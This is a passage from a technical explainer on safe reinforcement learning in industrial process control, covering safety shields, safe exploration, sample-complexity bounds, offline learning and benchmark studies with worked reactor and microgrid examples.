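Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. Circle is the lap-driving task described earlier. In Goal, the car has to reach a fixed point without touching a surrounding wall or any of four pillars. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

Both of their filters use a fallback policy trained to avoid collisions. The *value-based* filter switches to the fallback when a learned estimate of V falls below a threshold. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action if the simulated car safely reaches a near standstill within that horizon. With either filter, the car learned using soft actor–critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

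The comparison methods were CPO and SAC without a filter, the latter in runs that ended at the first violation.

| | Violations while learning the task | Return after training |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout filter | None in either task | About the same as SAC alone in Goal, clearly highest in Circle |
| SAC with value filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | About the same as SAC alone |
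| SAC alone | Second most in Goal, most in Circle | Reference |
| CPO | Most in Goal, second most in Circle | Much lower in both tasks at the same number of steps |

When Oh and colleagues trained CPO until it converged, its return matched that of the other methods in Goal. In Circle, its return reached the level of SAC alone but stayed below that of the car with the rollout filter. The early gap therefore shows slower learning. CPO also had smaller networks than SAC, with 64 neurons per hidden layer instead of 256, although the paper describes model capacity as identical across methods.

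The results are consistent with the theorem. Neither filter reduced the return, and the rollout filter prevented every counted collision. But this is only a limited test, because the theorem compares optimal policies and the optimal return in these tasks is unknown. The experiments also cannot show how much the walls themselves reduce the return, because a collision ended the run even without a filter.

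The training budgets also exclude training and tuning the filter. Its fallback policy took two million steps to train, 20 times the budget for Goal and 13 times the budget for Circle. For the value filter, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept those with the highest return and fewest violations. Testing thresholds in a simulator only takes computing time, but on a plant each unsuitable threshold could cause real violations.

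### What replaces stopping in a plant

The rollout filter has a guarantee because a stationary car cannot hit a wall, so the filter need not look beyond the point where the simulated car stops. It also simulates with the same dynamics as the car it protects.

A reactor has no equally simple way to stop. Closing the feed leaves unreacted material in the tank that continues to give off heat, so the tank can still overheat if the cooling pump fails at the same time. The filter's designer has to find another condition that the plant can hold indefinitely.

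A safety filter can use a complete shutdown as its fallback, with the feed closed and cooling at its maximum, if calculations show that this ends in a safe state. The filter can then let the policy run close to the limit, because a shutdown is nearly always available. But if a restart takes ten hours, each intervention is expensive. If the filter uses the plant's trip to shut down, the protection system also has to act more often.

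Another candidate is an ordinary operating point that the existing controller can hold, such as 90 °C under PID control. The filter then accepts an action only if the PID loops could bring the tank back to 90 °C without crossing the limit. An intervention reduces production for perhaps half an hour. However, a less capable backup controller makes the filter more restrictive. If the PID loops need 2 °C more room to recover than the best possible controller, the policy has to stay 2 °C lower. At €10 a degree, this extra caution costs €20 an hour.

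Either choice requires a model of how the plant behaves during recovery. Normal operating records may contain few examples, because a well-run plant seldom needs to recover.

### How filters lose reward

A filter can reduce reward if its safe set is too small. In the third reactor with a normal feed, the hottest pattern that the exact shield permits is 94, 95 and 96 °C in turn, an average of 95 °C. Suppose the designer assumed that, below 97 °C, the temperature could rise by up to 3 °C in a minute under half cooling, when the true maximum is 2 °C. The shield would then block half cooling at 95 °C as well. The hottest pattern would become 93, 94 and 95 °C, which is 1 °C cooler on average, so at €10 a degree the plant would lose €10 an hour.

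Model error in the other direction can look like a gain. If the designer forgot about warm feeds, the shield would treat 98 °C as safe, because full cooling holds the tank there when the feed is normal. The plant would run at 98 °C and earn €30 an hour more than with the exact shield, and in a month without warm feeds it would record no violations. But the first two consecutive minutes of warm feed would take the tank past 100 °C, whatever the controller did. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model, so comparing two shields by profit also requires comparing their models.

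Even a perfect filter can reduce the return of a policy that trained without it. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which such policies kept proposing unsafe actions and triggered repeated overrides, an effect called *chattering*. Suppose a policy heats a tank by 1 °C a minute, and whenever the tank reaches 97 °C, a filter applies full cooling for one minute, which lowers the temperature by 3 °C. The temperature cycles through 94, 95, 96 and 97 °C and averages 95.5 °C. A policy trained with the same filter could learn the valve position that holds 97 °C. The difference of 1.5 °C is worth €15 an hour, not counting wear on the valve.

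This loss is a learning shortfall, because a better policy behind the same filter would avoid it. The remedy is to train with the filter in place; loosening the filter would reduce safety unnecessarily. Oh and colleagues call their learner "filter-agnostic" because the policy receives no information about the filter, but the filter is active throughout training and affects what the policy learns. A filter that makes the smallest sufficient correction can also reduce chattering, since it would open the valve only far enough to stop the temperature rising.

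Filters can help or hinder learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that experience of unsafe states sometimes helps a learner to generalise, and that a restrictive shield can keep it from exploring thoroughly. But *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a demonstration in which a shield helped. A simulated drone delivers packages while a second drone may try to collide with it. The shielded learner had no collisions and learned in a fraction of the time, though the unshielded learner eventually reached a similar reward. Both received a penalty for collisions, so this demonstration also doesn't show how much the drone could have earned by ignoring collisions.

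### Shields that allow a stated risk

Modelling every possible disturbance as certain to happen at the worst moment can make a plant unprofitable or leave no safe action. Probabilistic shields instead account for how likely each disturbance is. Könighofer and colleagues favour a version in which an action is safe if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps is at most ε, assuming the most careful behaviour after that action. The finite horizon matters because even a very unlikely failure becomes almost certain if the plant runs long enough.

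In a second demonstration, a drone had to fly past buildings while wind pushed it off course with a probability of 5% in each cell. With ε = 0 over 20 steps, the shield forced the drone to fly all the way round a building, and its final reward was lower. With ε at 3% or 5%, the drone could fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. It learned faster and earned more reward than a drone with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

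The zero-risk shield permitted every route that carried no risk in the model, so the drone's lower reward came from the stricter limit rather than from excess caution in the shield. The unshielded drone took the shortest and riskiest route, and its reward included a penalty for crashes. Without that penalty, which J leaves out, the shielded drone might not have ranked above it.

This kind of shield can allow a total risk of failure above ε. Suppose a controller makes four decisions in a row, and each time it can take either a profitable action with a 10% risk of failure or a harmless action with no risk. At ε = 10%, the shield permits the profitable action every time, because the controller could still choose only harmless actions afterward. A policy that takes the profitable action all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

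Hamel-De le Court and colleagues close the gap by adding the remaining risk allowance to the state, much as *Sauté RL* adds the remaining budget. When the learner chooses an action, it also assigns an allowance to each state that might follow. The probability-weighted average of these allowances may not exceed the current allowance, and no state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it. In the example, the controller starts with an allowance of 0.1. If it takes the profitable action, which fails with probability 0.1, the failed state must receive an allowance of 1. The allowance q after a success must then satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9q = 0.1, so q = 0. After a success, the controller can therefore take only the harmless action, and the total risk is 10%.

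Every policy in this extended process provably respects the stated probability, both during and after training. If the shield uses the exact minimum risks, the best of these policies is also optimal among all policies that respect that probability. If the risks are slightly overestimated, the best policy's return approaches that optimum as the estimates improve, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the allowance. The method needs a finite model of all safety-relevant behaviour, with correct probabilities.

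In tests on small simulated tasks, the shielded learner stayed safe throughout. In the four grid worlds that gave a reward of 1 for reaching a target, it earned close to 1 after training, so the limits reduced its reward very little. It learned more slowly than PPO without a limit, especially where the straight route to the target led through lava. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned to respect the limits but didn't earn a good reward in some tasks.

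The test most like a process plant involved a data buffer that must not run empty. The buffer loses an average of 0.7 packets a step and gains 0.9 on the fast setting or 0.1 on the slow one. The safety limit allowed at most a 0.001 probability of using the fast setting in more than 20 of 40 steps. Using each setting half the time gives an average inflow of 0.5 packets a step, less than the outflow, so the buffer tends to empty. Even the shielded learner's reward stayed below zero, the value for a buffer that never runs out. Some of that gap results from the limit itself, so a better shield could not close it completely.

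Guarantees are weaker without a model. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a learned critic to estimate the lowest total of the violation signal achievable after each action. The shield mixes the learner's choice with the safest known action so that the expected total stays within a budget. In one of the paper's examples, the budget is 0.5 and the best policy takes two actions with equal probability, for a reward of 0.5. A classic shield would forbid one of those actions outright because it rules out every violation, while the budget limits only the average.

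The bound on violations exceeds the starting allowance by 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor for violations. At γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which equals the entire budget in four of the six robot tasks the paper tests. The proof that the shield preserves the optimum covers only deterministic plants, so it does not apply to a tank with a variable feed.

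In those tests, which used three seeds per task, the method did better than the bound suggests. In a running task, it stayed within the budget and achieved a higher return than CPO. In the two goal-driving tasks, its average stayed below or close to the budget, while CPO exceeded the budget but achieved a higher return. Because the two methods ended with different amounts of violation, the gap in return reflects both the shield and CPO's looser behaviour.

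*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the exact approach to nested requirements. In its tests, the system must, with probability at least q, always remain in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of avoiding failure forever. An owner could have a human operator take over in any other state. The method is provably safe during training and optimal among policies that satisfy the rule, again given a known finite model. The largest test, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states after the researchers removed everything irrelevant to safety. The experiments vary q between 0.5 and 0.9 to measure how a stricter requirement affects reward. The shield adds no caution of its own at the optimum, so any difference in reward that remains after full training is due to the stricter requirement.

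## The cost of learning without unsafe experiments

An exact shield needs a model of everything relevant to safety before training starts. Without one, the learner has to find out on the plant which actions are safe, and the plant usually earns less in the meantime. The four quantities defined earlier leave out this loss because they compare finished policies. In the second reactor, the old loops earned 80 units an hour and the trained policy earns 85. Suppose the policy spent 60 days learning on the plant and averaged 70 units an hour while doing so. The owner would have given up 14,400 units compared with the old loops, and the finished policy would need another 120 days to earn them back.

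Theorists usually compare the learner with the best safe policy instead of the incumbent. They add up the difference in return over all training runs and call the total *regret*. The best safe policy in the second reactor earns 94 units an hour, which is 24 more than the learner averaged, so the regret over the 60 days (1,440 hours) is 24 × 1,440, or 34,560 units. Two methods can end with the same policy and still have very different regret.

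### Expanding the safe region from inside

*Safe exploration* requires every policy used during learning to be safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) calls this requirement the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. Each policy has to be safe indefinitely because the plant keeps running. The paper adds that a learner cannot meet the requirement by stopping just before an unsafe state.

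The learner therefore starts from a policy known to be safe, often the existing controller, and tries small changes. A week of running the first reactor at 90 °C provides a lot of information about how it behaves at 91 °C but very little about 98 °C. The known safe region grows in small steps and may stop growing before it includes the best policy.

Suppose a fourth reactor runs steadily at low and high feed rates, but its temperature swings past the limit at rates in between. The best low-feed policy earns 83 units an hour and the best high-feed policy earns 94. A learner that starts at a low feed rate and changes it gradually cannot reach high feed rates safely. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the set of safe policies can be disconnected, and their guarantee covers only the part connected to the starting policies. Staying safe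 therefore loses 11 units an hour, which further training would not recover. An engineer who already knew a safe high-feed policy could recover them by adding it to the starting set.

### A gas turbine in simulation

An early industrial example dates from 2008. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a gas turbine in which more fuel produces more power but can also cause "humming", vibrations in the combustion chamber that may damage the machine. At each step the controller raises the fuel level f by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or keeps it. The humming h and the reward r then follow from the new fuel level:

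h ← max(2fh, f/5)

r = 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)²

A reward below −1 counts as damage.

Humming can grow when f is above 0.5 and shrinks when f is below it. Because the fuel level changes slowly, a state can have a high reward when damage is already unavoidable. At f = 0.8 and h = 2.4, the reward is about 2.4, twice the best policy's long-run average. But even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming climbs to about 8.6 before it falls, and the reward drops to about −1.9.

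Hans and colleagues gave the learner a backup policy and a safety function. The backup policy, which represents an existing controller, raises the fuel level when it is at or below 0.4 and lowers it otherwise. By the paper's formulas, it averages a reward of about 0.73. The safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the learner took a given action and then handed control to the backup policy. The learner tries only actions that are safe by this estimate, and it tries all of them in the states it has already reached before moving one step further out.

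In a second experiment, the researchers trained the backup policy on a teacher's run of only 324 steps. That policy was less safe, so the safety function ruled out actions too early and the learner explored a smaller area.

Exploration caused no damage in either experiment. Afterwards, a neural-network method found a policy with the optimal average reward of 1.166 from either set of data. A simpler method reached 1.164 and 1.132, at most 3% below the optimum. Safe exploration therefore reduced the final return little or not at all, because the explored area covered enough to learn an optimal or near-optimal policy. However, the simulated turbine had only two state variables and no random disturbances. The results also exclude the reward received during exploration.

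### Exploring with an uncertain model

Later methods differ mainly in how much prior knowledge they require. *AlwaysSafe* (2021) needs a compact model of the dynamics that matter for safety, much as a shield does. Its learner starts with a conservative policy and moves to a greedy one without violating the constraint.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) instead learns the model during exploration, starting from a set of safe policies. The data leave a range of plausible models, and a policy qualifies only if its expected violations stay within the budget under the worst of them. In the first phase, the algorithm runs the qualifying policy whose outcome is most uncertain, deliberately giving up return for information. The new data narrow the range of models, so the set of qualifying policies grows. The algorithm starts to maximise reward only in the second phase. The theory guarantees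 a near-optimal return only among the policies that the growing set can reach.

As and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. It caused no violations in ten episodes of exploration, but it earned a lower final reward than two less cautious methods, both of which violated the constraint while learning. In robot tasks with camera images, it caused far fewer violations than earlier methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. Training on these tasks began with 200,000 steps in which the researchers did not penalise violations. A plant owner would have to replace that phase with existing records, a simulator or closely supervised operation.

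Vignola and colleagues try to sacrifice less return to exploration. Their algorithm chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward as long as running it would provide enough new information, and explores further only when it would not. On the same pendulum and cart tasks, with five random seeds each, it met the constraint in every episode and achieved a near-optimal return. It also learned on a real remote-controlled race car, improving on its starting policy's reward while staying within the safety budget. In both this method and *ActSafe*, "safe" means that *expected* violations per episode stay within the budget, which is weaker than a hard limit.

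*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) tests a safety layer on connected water tanks whose levels must stay between 45% and 87%. The levels stayed within these limits over about 2,000 seconds and five rounds of learning, and by the third round they were settling at their targets. Without the layer, one level with a target of 45.2% fell to 44.8%, so raising that target by half a percentage point might have been enough to prevent the violation. The test measures how well the levels follow their targets, not how much profit a plant would lose.

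### How much more data strictness requires

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many training runs are enough to find a near-optimal policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers are

S·A·H³/ε² if the policy may exceed its budget by up to ε,

S·A·H⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed its budget at all.

S is the number of states and A is the number of actions, and the learner needs data on their combinations. H is the number of steps in a run. The reward and the violation signal at each step lie between 0 and 1. ε is the shortfall in return that the owner accepts, and halving it requires four times as many runs. ζ is the slack in the budget, which is the budget minus the lowest expected total of violations that any policy can achieve.

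Requiring strict compliance with the safety budget multiplies the bound on the number of runs by H²/ζ², where H is the number of decisions per run and ζ is the budget minus the safest policy's average. Suppose a run is a day with 24 hourly decisions, and the budget is an average of two hours a day above the limit. If the safest policy averages one hour, ζ is 1 and the factor is 576. If it averages 1.9 hours, ζ is 0.1 and the factor is 57,600. With a budget of zero, ζ is zero and the bound is infinite.

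The factor H/ζ comes from errors in the estimated violations. To be sure of meeting the budget, the learner has to aim for a slightly stricter one, and each unit of tightening lowers the return by roughly the multiplier. The multiplier can be as high as H/ζ, because the frontier is concave and the return cannot rise by more than H in total. To keep the lost return below ε, the tightening must be at most about εζ/H, and the estimates must be at least that accurate. Making an estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as much data, so H/ζ is squared in the bound. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) uses the same rescaling in its proof, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also finds a factor of 1/ζ² for processes that run without a fixed end.

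A better algorithm cannot remove this factor in general. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves a matching lower bound for discounted problems, which holds even when the learner has a simulator that can start from any state. The paper concludes that a constrained problem is as easy as an unconstrained one if small violations are acceptable, but inherently harder otherwise.

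The bounds are useful for comparing requirements but not for planning a project. With 100 temperatures, 100 concentrations and 20 valve positions, even the looser formula gives 2.8 billion days at ε = 1. Practical methods need far less data because they assume that similar states behave similarly. The strict bound also applies only to the final policy, so training runs may still exceed the budget.

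Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, study the harder case, in which the limit applies at every step of training. They prove that in the worst case the regret of any safe algorithm is at least

max{ dH√K/(16√2), H/(24Δ²) },

provided that the number of runs K is large enough. Here d is the number of features in the model. Δ is the room that the known safe behaviour leaves below the limit, on a scale from 0 to 1, after an allowance for variation in the next state. The second term does not grow with K, so it acts like an entrance fee. With 24 steps per run, it is 100 units of return at Δ = 0.1 and 10,000 at Δ = 0.01, when a single run can earn at most 24. An incumbent that already operates close to the limit therefore makes safe learning more expensive, and it may also leave less profit to gain.

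### Learning from plant records

Offline reinforcement learning avoids experiments by training on a fixed set of records. According to *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022), a learner cannot discover operations that are missing from the records, but it can combine parts of recorded operations into a better sequence. If one shift heats the reactor quickly and another holds it steady near the limit, the learned policy can do both.

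Ordinary Q-learning tends to fail on such data because its update uses the highest estimated value among the possible next actions, including actions nobody has tried. Suppose operators always opened the cooling valve 40% at 95 °C, and the true value of that action is 200. The network has no data on a 10% opening and guesses 230, although the true value is 120 because the tank would overheat and trip. The update uses the 230, and the error spreads to every state that leads to 95 °C. Even if the network's guesses are too low as often as they are too high, taking the maximum favours the high ones. A learner on the plant would try the 10% opening and correct its estimate, but an offline learner never does. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) add in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that records of safe operation contain no unsafe outcomes, so the data don't directly show which untried actions are dangerous.

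*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) counters this by penalising high values for actions outside the data. In a common version, the training loss includes an extra term for each recorded state s and action a_rec:

α [ ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ],

where the sum runs over all actions a. The logarithm is close to the highest value of any action, so in the example the bracket is about 230 − 200 = 30. Training shrinks it by lowering the value of the 10% opening and raising that of the 40% opening. The weight α determines how strong this effect is.

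The same penalty also applies to untried actions that would have been better. If the records never go above 95 °C, CQL penalizes a profitable and safe move to 97 °C just as it penalizes a move that trips the plant. With a high α the policy stays close to what the operators did, and with a low α the overestimation returns. Lim and colleagues also point out that staying close to the data does not make a policy safe. If the operators often let the tank exceed 100 °C, a policy trained on their records may do so too.

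Their own method assumes that the data come from a policy π_b that stays within a safe set. Apart from a small smoothing term, the new policy is

π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

Suppose the operators set the valve to 40% open nine times in ten and to 30% open the rest of the time, and that the 40% opening has a value of 200 and the 30% opening a value of 210. The new policy chooses the better 30% opening 11% of the time at λ = 100, 23% at λ = 10 and 94% at λ = 2. Without the smoothing term, an opening that the operators never used has a probability of zero at any λ.

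Lim and colleagues tested the method on the cart-pole balancing task. With discrete actions, it learned the optimal policy, while most comparison methods failed or were unstable. With continuous actions and a π_b estimated from a dataset, it was overly cautious and its return was low. Some comparison methods did better in that setting because they extrapolated beyond the data.

### Scoring a policy that has never run

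Before installing a new policy, the owner would like to estimate its return from the old records. This is *off-policy evaluation*. A standard method, *importance weighting*, multiplies the return of each recorded run by the ratio

π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)

for every step in the run. If the operators chose a 30% opening in a fifth of cases and the new policy always chooses it, each matching step has a weight of 5, which makes up for the four-fifths of steps that don't match. Over ten steps, only about one recorded run in ten million matches throughout, and that run has a weight of about ten million. In practice, the estimate would depend on a few lucky runs, if there were any.

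A deterministic controller never tries other actions by chance. If the old controller always opened the valve 40% in a given state, the records contain no 30% opening there. When the new policy would choose 30%, every recorded step in that state has a weight of zero, so these records cannot be used to estimate the new policy's return.

A deterministic *new* policy causes a similar problem when the valve can take any position, because the records will almost never contain the exact position it chooses. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (2020) discusses counting nearby positions as well, a partial remedy that works only if the old controller varied its actions enough to produce some.

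*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this difficulty in a real chiller plant. The project had less than a year of records from a deterministic, hard-coded controller, and many of the actions never changed. A model could predict the results of those actions well and still be wrong about the results of the learned controller's actions, so the records were poor data for both training and evaluation. Data from the learned controller covered a much wider range of actions, but it could be collected only once that controller was running the plant.

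Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023) observe in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* that most off-policy methods give no guarantee of accuracy. Their method produces an interval that contains the new policy's true reward with a chosen probability. The interval shows how uncertain the reward estimate is, but it does not supply the missing experience.

An owner can collect better records by deliberately varying the old controller's setpoint. In the first reactor, ordinary disturbances have a standard deviation of 2 °C. Adding independent random setpoint changes with a standard deviation of 1 °C raises the total standard deviation to about 2.24 °C. To keep the tank below its limit 99% of the time, the owner must increase the back-off from 4.7 to 5.2 °C. This costs the plant about €5.50 an hour, or €4,000 a month, for as long as the owner collects the data.

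## What safe learners lose in simulated plants

Measuring how much return a safe learner gives up requires J_limit, the best return any policy can achieve within the limits. J_limit is unknown for most plants, even in simulation. Planning problems without randomness are an exception, because an optimisation solver can find the best plan that satisfies every constraint and prove that it is optimal.

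### Nine tasks with a known optimum

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Purdue University and ExxonMobil, turned nine planning problems of this kind from industry into learning tasks. Three concern power systems, two concern batch scheduling in a chemical plant, two concern air separation plants, one concerns blending, and one concerns a supply chain. The learner sets schedules and quantities, which in a working plant are set at the level above the control loops. Five of the tasks show the range.

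| Task | What the learner decides | What the reward includes | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | Orders on eleven supply routes over 30 days | Sales minus purchasing, storage, operating and backlog costs | Orders or stocks beyond capacity, too large a backlog |
| Unit commitment | Which of five generators run each hour, and at what output, for a day | Generation and switching costs, penalties for unmet demand and missing reserve | Switching a generator again too soon, changing its output too fast |
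| Grid storage | Generator output, battery use and deliberate power cuts on a small grid for a day | Costs of fuel, balancing power and power cuts | Controls or grid conditions outside their bounds, power imbalance |
| Blending | Purchases, flows through four blenders and sales over six periods | Sales minus purchasing and flow costs | Off-specification product, excess stock, filling and emptying a blender at once |
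| Maintenance scheduling | Load and repairs of three compressors, outside gas purchases, over 30 days | Costs of electricity and purchased gas | Repairs too early or too late, supply that misses demand |

The first version of the study, from June 2025, compared five constrained learning algorithms over ten evaluation episodes each. The version Ramanujam and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 compares eight, including CPO, several Lagrangian methods, P3O (which adds a penalty for violations to PPO), and OnCRPO (which switches between raising return and reducing violations).

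Most of the tasks repeat exactly from one episode to the next, so ten episodes are enough to measure a trained policy's reward, but they show little about how another training run would turn out. The repetition also makes the solver a fair benchmark. Demand is the same in every episode, so a learner can acquire all the information the solver uses, which was not true of the optimum in the bedroom-heating study.

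### The gaps and their violations

Some of the first version's results look quite different once the violations stand next to the return.

| Task and learner | Result compared with the constrained optimum | Violation total |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory management, best learner | About 33% less profit | 0 |
| Unit commitment, best learner | About 11% higher cost | 9.19 |
| Unit commitment, P3O | About 2.8 times the cost | 0 |
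| Maintenance scheduling, P3O | About 3% better | 752 |

In grid storage, the best learner's costs were about 67% above the optimum. In blending, the learners earned almost nothing, while the solver's plan earned about 1,800.

None of these gaps includes the reward lost to the safety constraints themselves, because the solver had to respect them too. Each gap is J_limit − J_trained, which is the loss to caution plus the learning shortfall. In the second reactor, the same method would give a gap of 9 units, which excludes the 6 lost to the limit itself. Measuring that loss would require solving the task again without its safety constraints.

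Nearly all of the gap in these tasks is probably learning shortfall. The learners had no shield or back-off, and without disturbances they needed no safety margin. In the published version, they also had a budget of 25 for the violation signal, while the solver had to satisfy every constraint. A looser budget cannot lower the best attainable return, so a learner's true shortfall is at least as large as its gap.

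In the two rows for unit commitment, with the optimal cost set at 100, one learner costs 111 and has a violation total of 9.19, while P3O costs about 280 and has no violations. The solver also has no violations, at a cost of 100, so the constraints explain none of the difference of about 169 between the learners. Without the optimum for comparison, a reader could mistake that difference for the cost of removing the violations.

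In maintenance scheduling, P3O's extra 3% in reward came with a violation total about thirty times the budget of 25. The reward counts the cost of electricity and purchased gas, but unmet demand appears only in the violation signal. A policy can therefore save money by supplying too little gas or postponing repairs. A plant that did so would lose customers or compressors, but the return would not include those losses.

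### What a violation and a cost contain

The violation totals are not comparable across tasks. In several tasks, the simulator corrects an infeasible action before carrying it out. If a learner in unit commitment orders a generator to stop before its minimum running time is over, the simulator keeps the generator on and records a violation. The batch-scheduling tasks also count the difference between the proposed and corrected actions toward the violation total. Part of a total like 9.19 may therefore come from orders that the simulated machine never received. In a real plant, engineers would have to build a shield to make these corrections.

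Unit commitment and grid storage subtract both monetary costs and penalties for unmet demand from the reward, so a learner whose combined cost is 67% above the optimum may have burned more fuel, cut off more customers, or both.

The published version of the study defines "reasonable optimality" as a reward within 35% of the optimum and a violation total below 25. By that standard, at least one algorithm solved five of eight test cases, including grid storage. The earlier gap of 67% was therefore not inherent to the task, unless the test case changed between versions. The standard is loose, however, since an inventory learner can meet it while earning a third less than the attainable profit.

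No algorithm did well in every case. The most consistent was the Lagrangian version of TRPO, which stayed within the budget in five of the eight cases and met both parts of the standard in three. Ramanujam and colleagues link the variable results of P3O and OnCRPO to their sensitivity to how the penalty adapts and how the method switches objectives. Better settings might therefore close part of the gap. The published figures describe particular trained policies, not the best the algorithms could achieve, but each additional round of tuning would take computing time.

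Results also differed greatly between the last round of training and the evaluation that followed. In grid storage, two algorithms' violations changed by more than 30% and by more than 100 in absolute terms. One was the algorithm the study ranks best for that task, so checking it against the budget on training data alone would have been misleading.

### Why blending is so hard to learn

When a plant mixes two streams, the sulphur content of the blend depends on each stream's flow multiplied by its sulphur concentration. These multiplications make the problem *nonconvex*, meaning a plan halfway between two good ones can be bad. The rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time makes this worse.

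Suppose one good plan fills blender A while blender B empties, and another does the reverse. Halfway between them, both blenders fill and empty at once, which breaks the rule. A learner that changes its policy in small steps has to pass through plans that break the rule to get from one good plan to the other. Random exploration also tends to break the rule, because adding a little noise to every flow nearly always leaves some blender filling and emptying at once.

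The zero-gap theorem relies on policies that can choose at random between two plans. Many neural policies output one average action with noise around it, so they cannot represent that choice, which limits the theorem's use. A plant that buys, moves and sells nothing breaks few rules but earns zero, which is close to what the learners earned in blending.

All algorithms learned slowly in the batch-scheduling tasks. A batch started now uses raw material immediately but delivers its product several periods later, and until then it occupies equipment that another batch may need. Ramanujam and colleagues point out that violations can also appear long after the decision that caused them, which makes it difficult for a learner to identify that decision.

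An owner who faced these exact tasks would have no reason to use a learner, since the solver respects every constraint and earns more reward than any learner that does the same. Learning becomes more attractive when demand or equipment behaves unpredictably, or when a plan is needed faster than a solver can compute one. The published version introduces some unpredictability through a maintenance task in which compressors fail at random. Most algorithms performed about as well as they had without the failures. However, the solver's result for that task assumes advance knowledge of every failure, so it is only an upper bound on the achievable reward and can't show exactly how far the learners fall short.

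### A microgrid compared with its existing rules

Most simulation studies of plants have no optimum to compare with, so they compare with the incumbent controller. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) does this for a village with no connection to the main grid, where a wind turbine, a battery and two diesel-type generators must meet demand every minute. The simulation uses a year of recorded demand and wind from real microgrids. The reward is minus the fuel consumed, minus a weighted term for battery wear.

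The controller must normally keep the battery between 10% and 90% of its capacity. Each generator needs three minutes to warm up and five to cool down, must run for at least half an hour once started, and may not average more than 70% of its nominal power over 48 hours of operation. Two running generators must share the load equally. Above all, supply must never fall short of demand.

A single shield covering every constraint would be hard to design and check, so Nekoei and colleagues give each device its own small shield and add two more, one for the pair of generators and one for the whole grid. Each handles only the constraints at its own level. The grid shield simulates the next nine minutes, because a generator that has just begun to cool down can be unavailable for up to eight. The simulation assumes a worst case in which demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record, with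 every generator starting as soon as it can. If the village would run short of power, the shield changes the proposed start or stop command.

Over 100 test days, and averaged over ten training runs, the learned controller used 24% less fuel than a set of rules that utilities use today, with similar battery wear and no constraint violations. The study does not compute an optimum, so it cannot show how close the controller came to the best possible return within the limits, or how much the limits increased fuel use.

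Part of the saving may arise because the existing rules always keep at least one generator running, even when the wind alone could supply the village. At its minimum output of 120 kW, a generator burns 40 litres an hour, 30 for power and 10 for being on. The learner is allowed to switch both generators off when the shield's worst case permits it. An engineer could add the same permission to the existing rules, which would shrink the learner's gain.

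The study gives some evidence about learning shortfalls. A learner trained with a penalty for shortages but no look-ahead shield used more fuel than the shielded learner, wore the battery slightly more and still left the village short of power at times. A Lagrangian learner avoided shortages but also used more fuel than the shielded one. As in the driving experiments, training behind the shield led to a better policy. Penalising the learner whenever the shield stepped in made the policy worse, because the learner kept generators on longer to avoid the penalty.

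None of this measures how much fuel the shield wastes by being too cautious. Its look-ahead assumes that demand will rise at its record rate while the wind drops at its record rate. The two seldom happen together, so the shield must sometimes keep a generator running that a perfect shield would let stop. Measuring that waste would require comparing the fuel used by the best policy under each shield.

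The absence of violations also depends on the simulation. The shield predicts the grid's behavior with an exact copy of the simulated devices, and its worst case comes from historical records. That worst case doesn't include a real generator failing to start. The learner could also train on any day of the year from which the test days were drawn, so it may have been tested on days it had trained on.

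### A gate before the plant

After a policy succeeds in simulation, the plant's owner must still decide whether to install it. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical test for that decision. They tried it on two simulated continuous processes. One is a proprietary model of a paper machine, which must keep the paper's weight within 2% of its target and the moisture within 1.5%. The other is the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements, 12 manipulated variables and 21 possible disturbances.

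The test begins with a "contract" that describes the expected operating conditions, 70% of them normal and 30% under stress such as sensor noise or a sticking valve. In each scenario the policy gets the score

f = 1 − (0.5 v + 0.3 CVaR + 0.2 t_rec/H),

where v is the violation rate, CVaR a measure of the worst outcomes and t_rec/H the recovery time as a share of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios.

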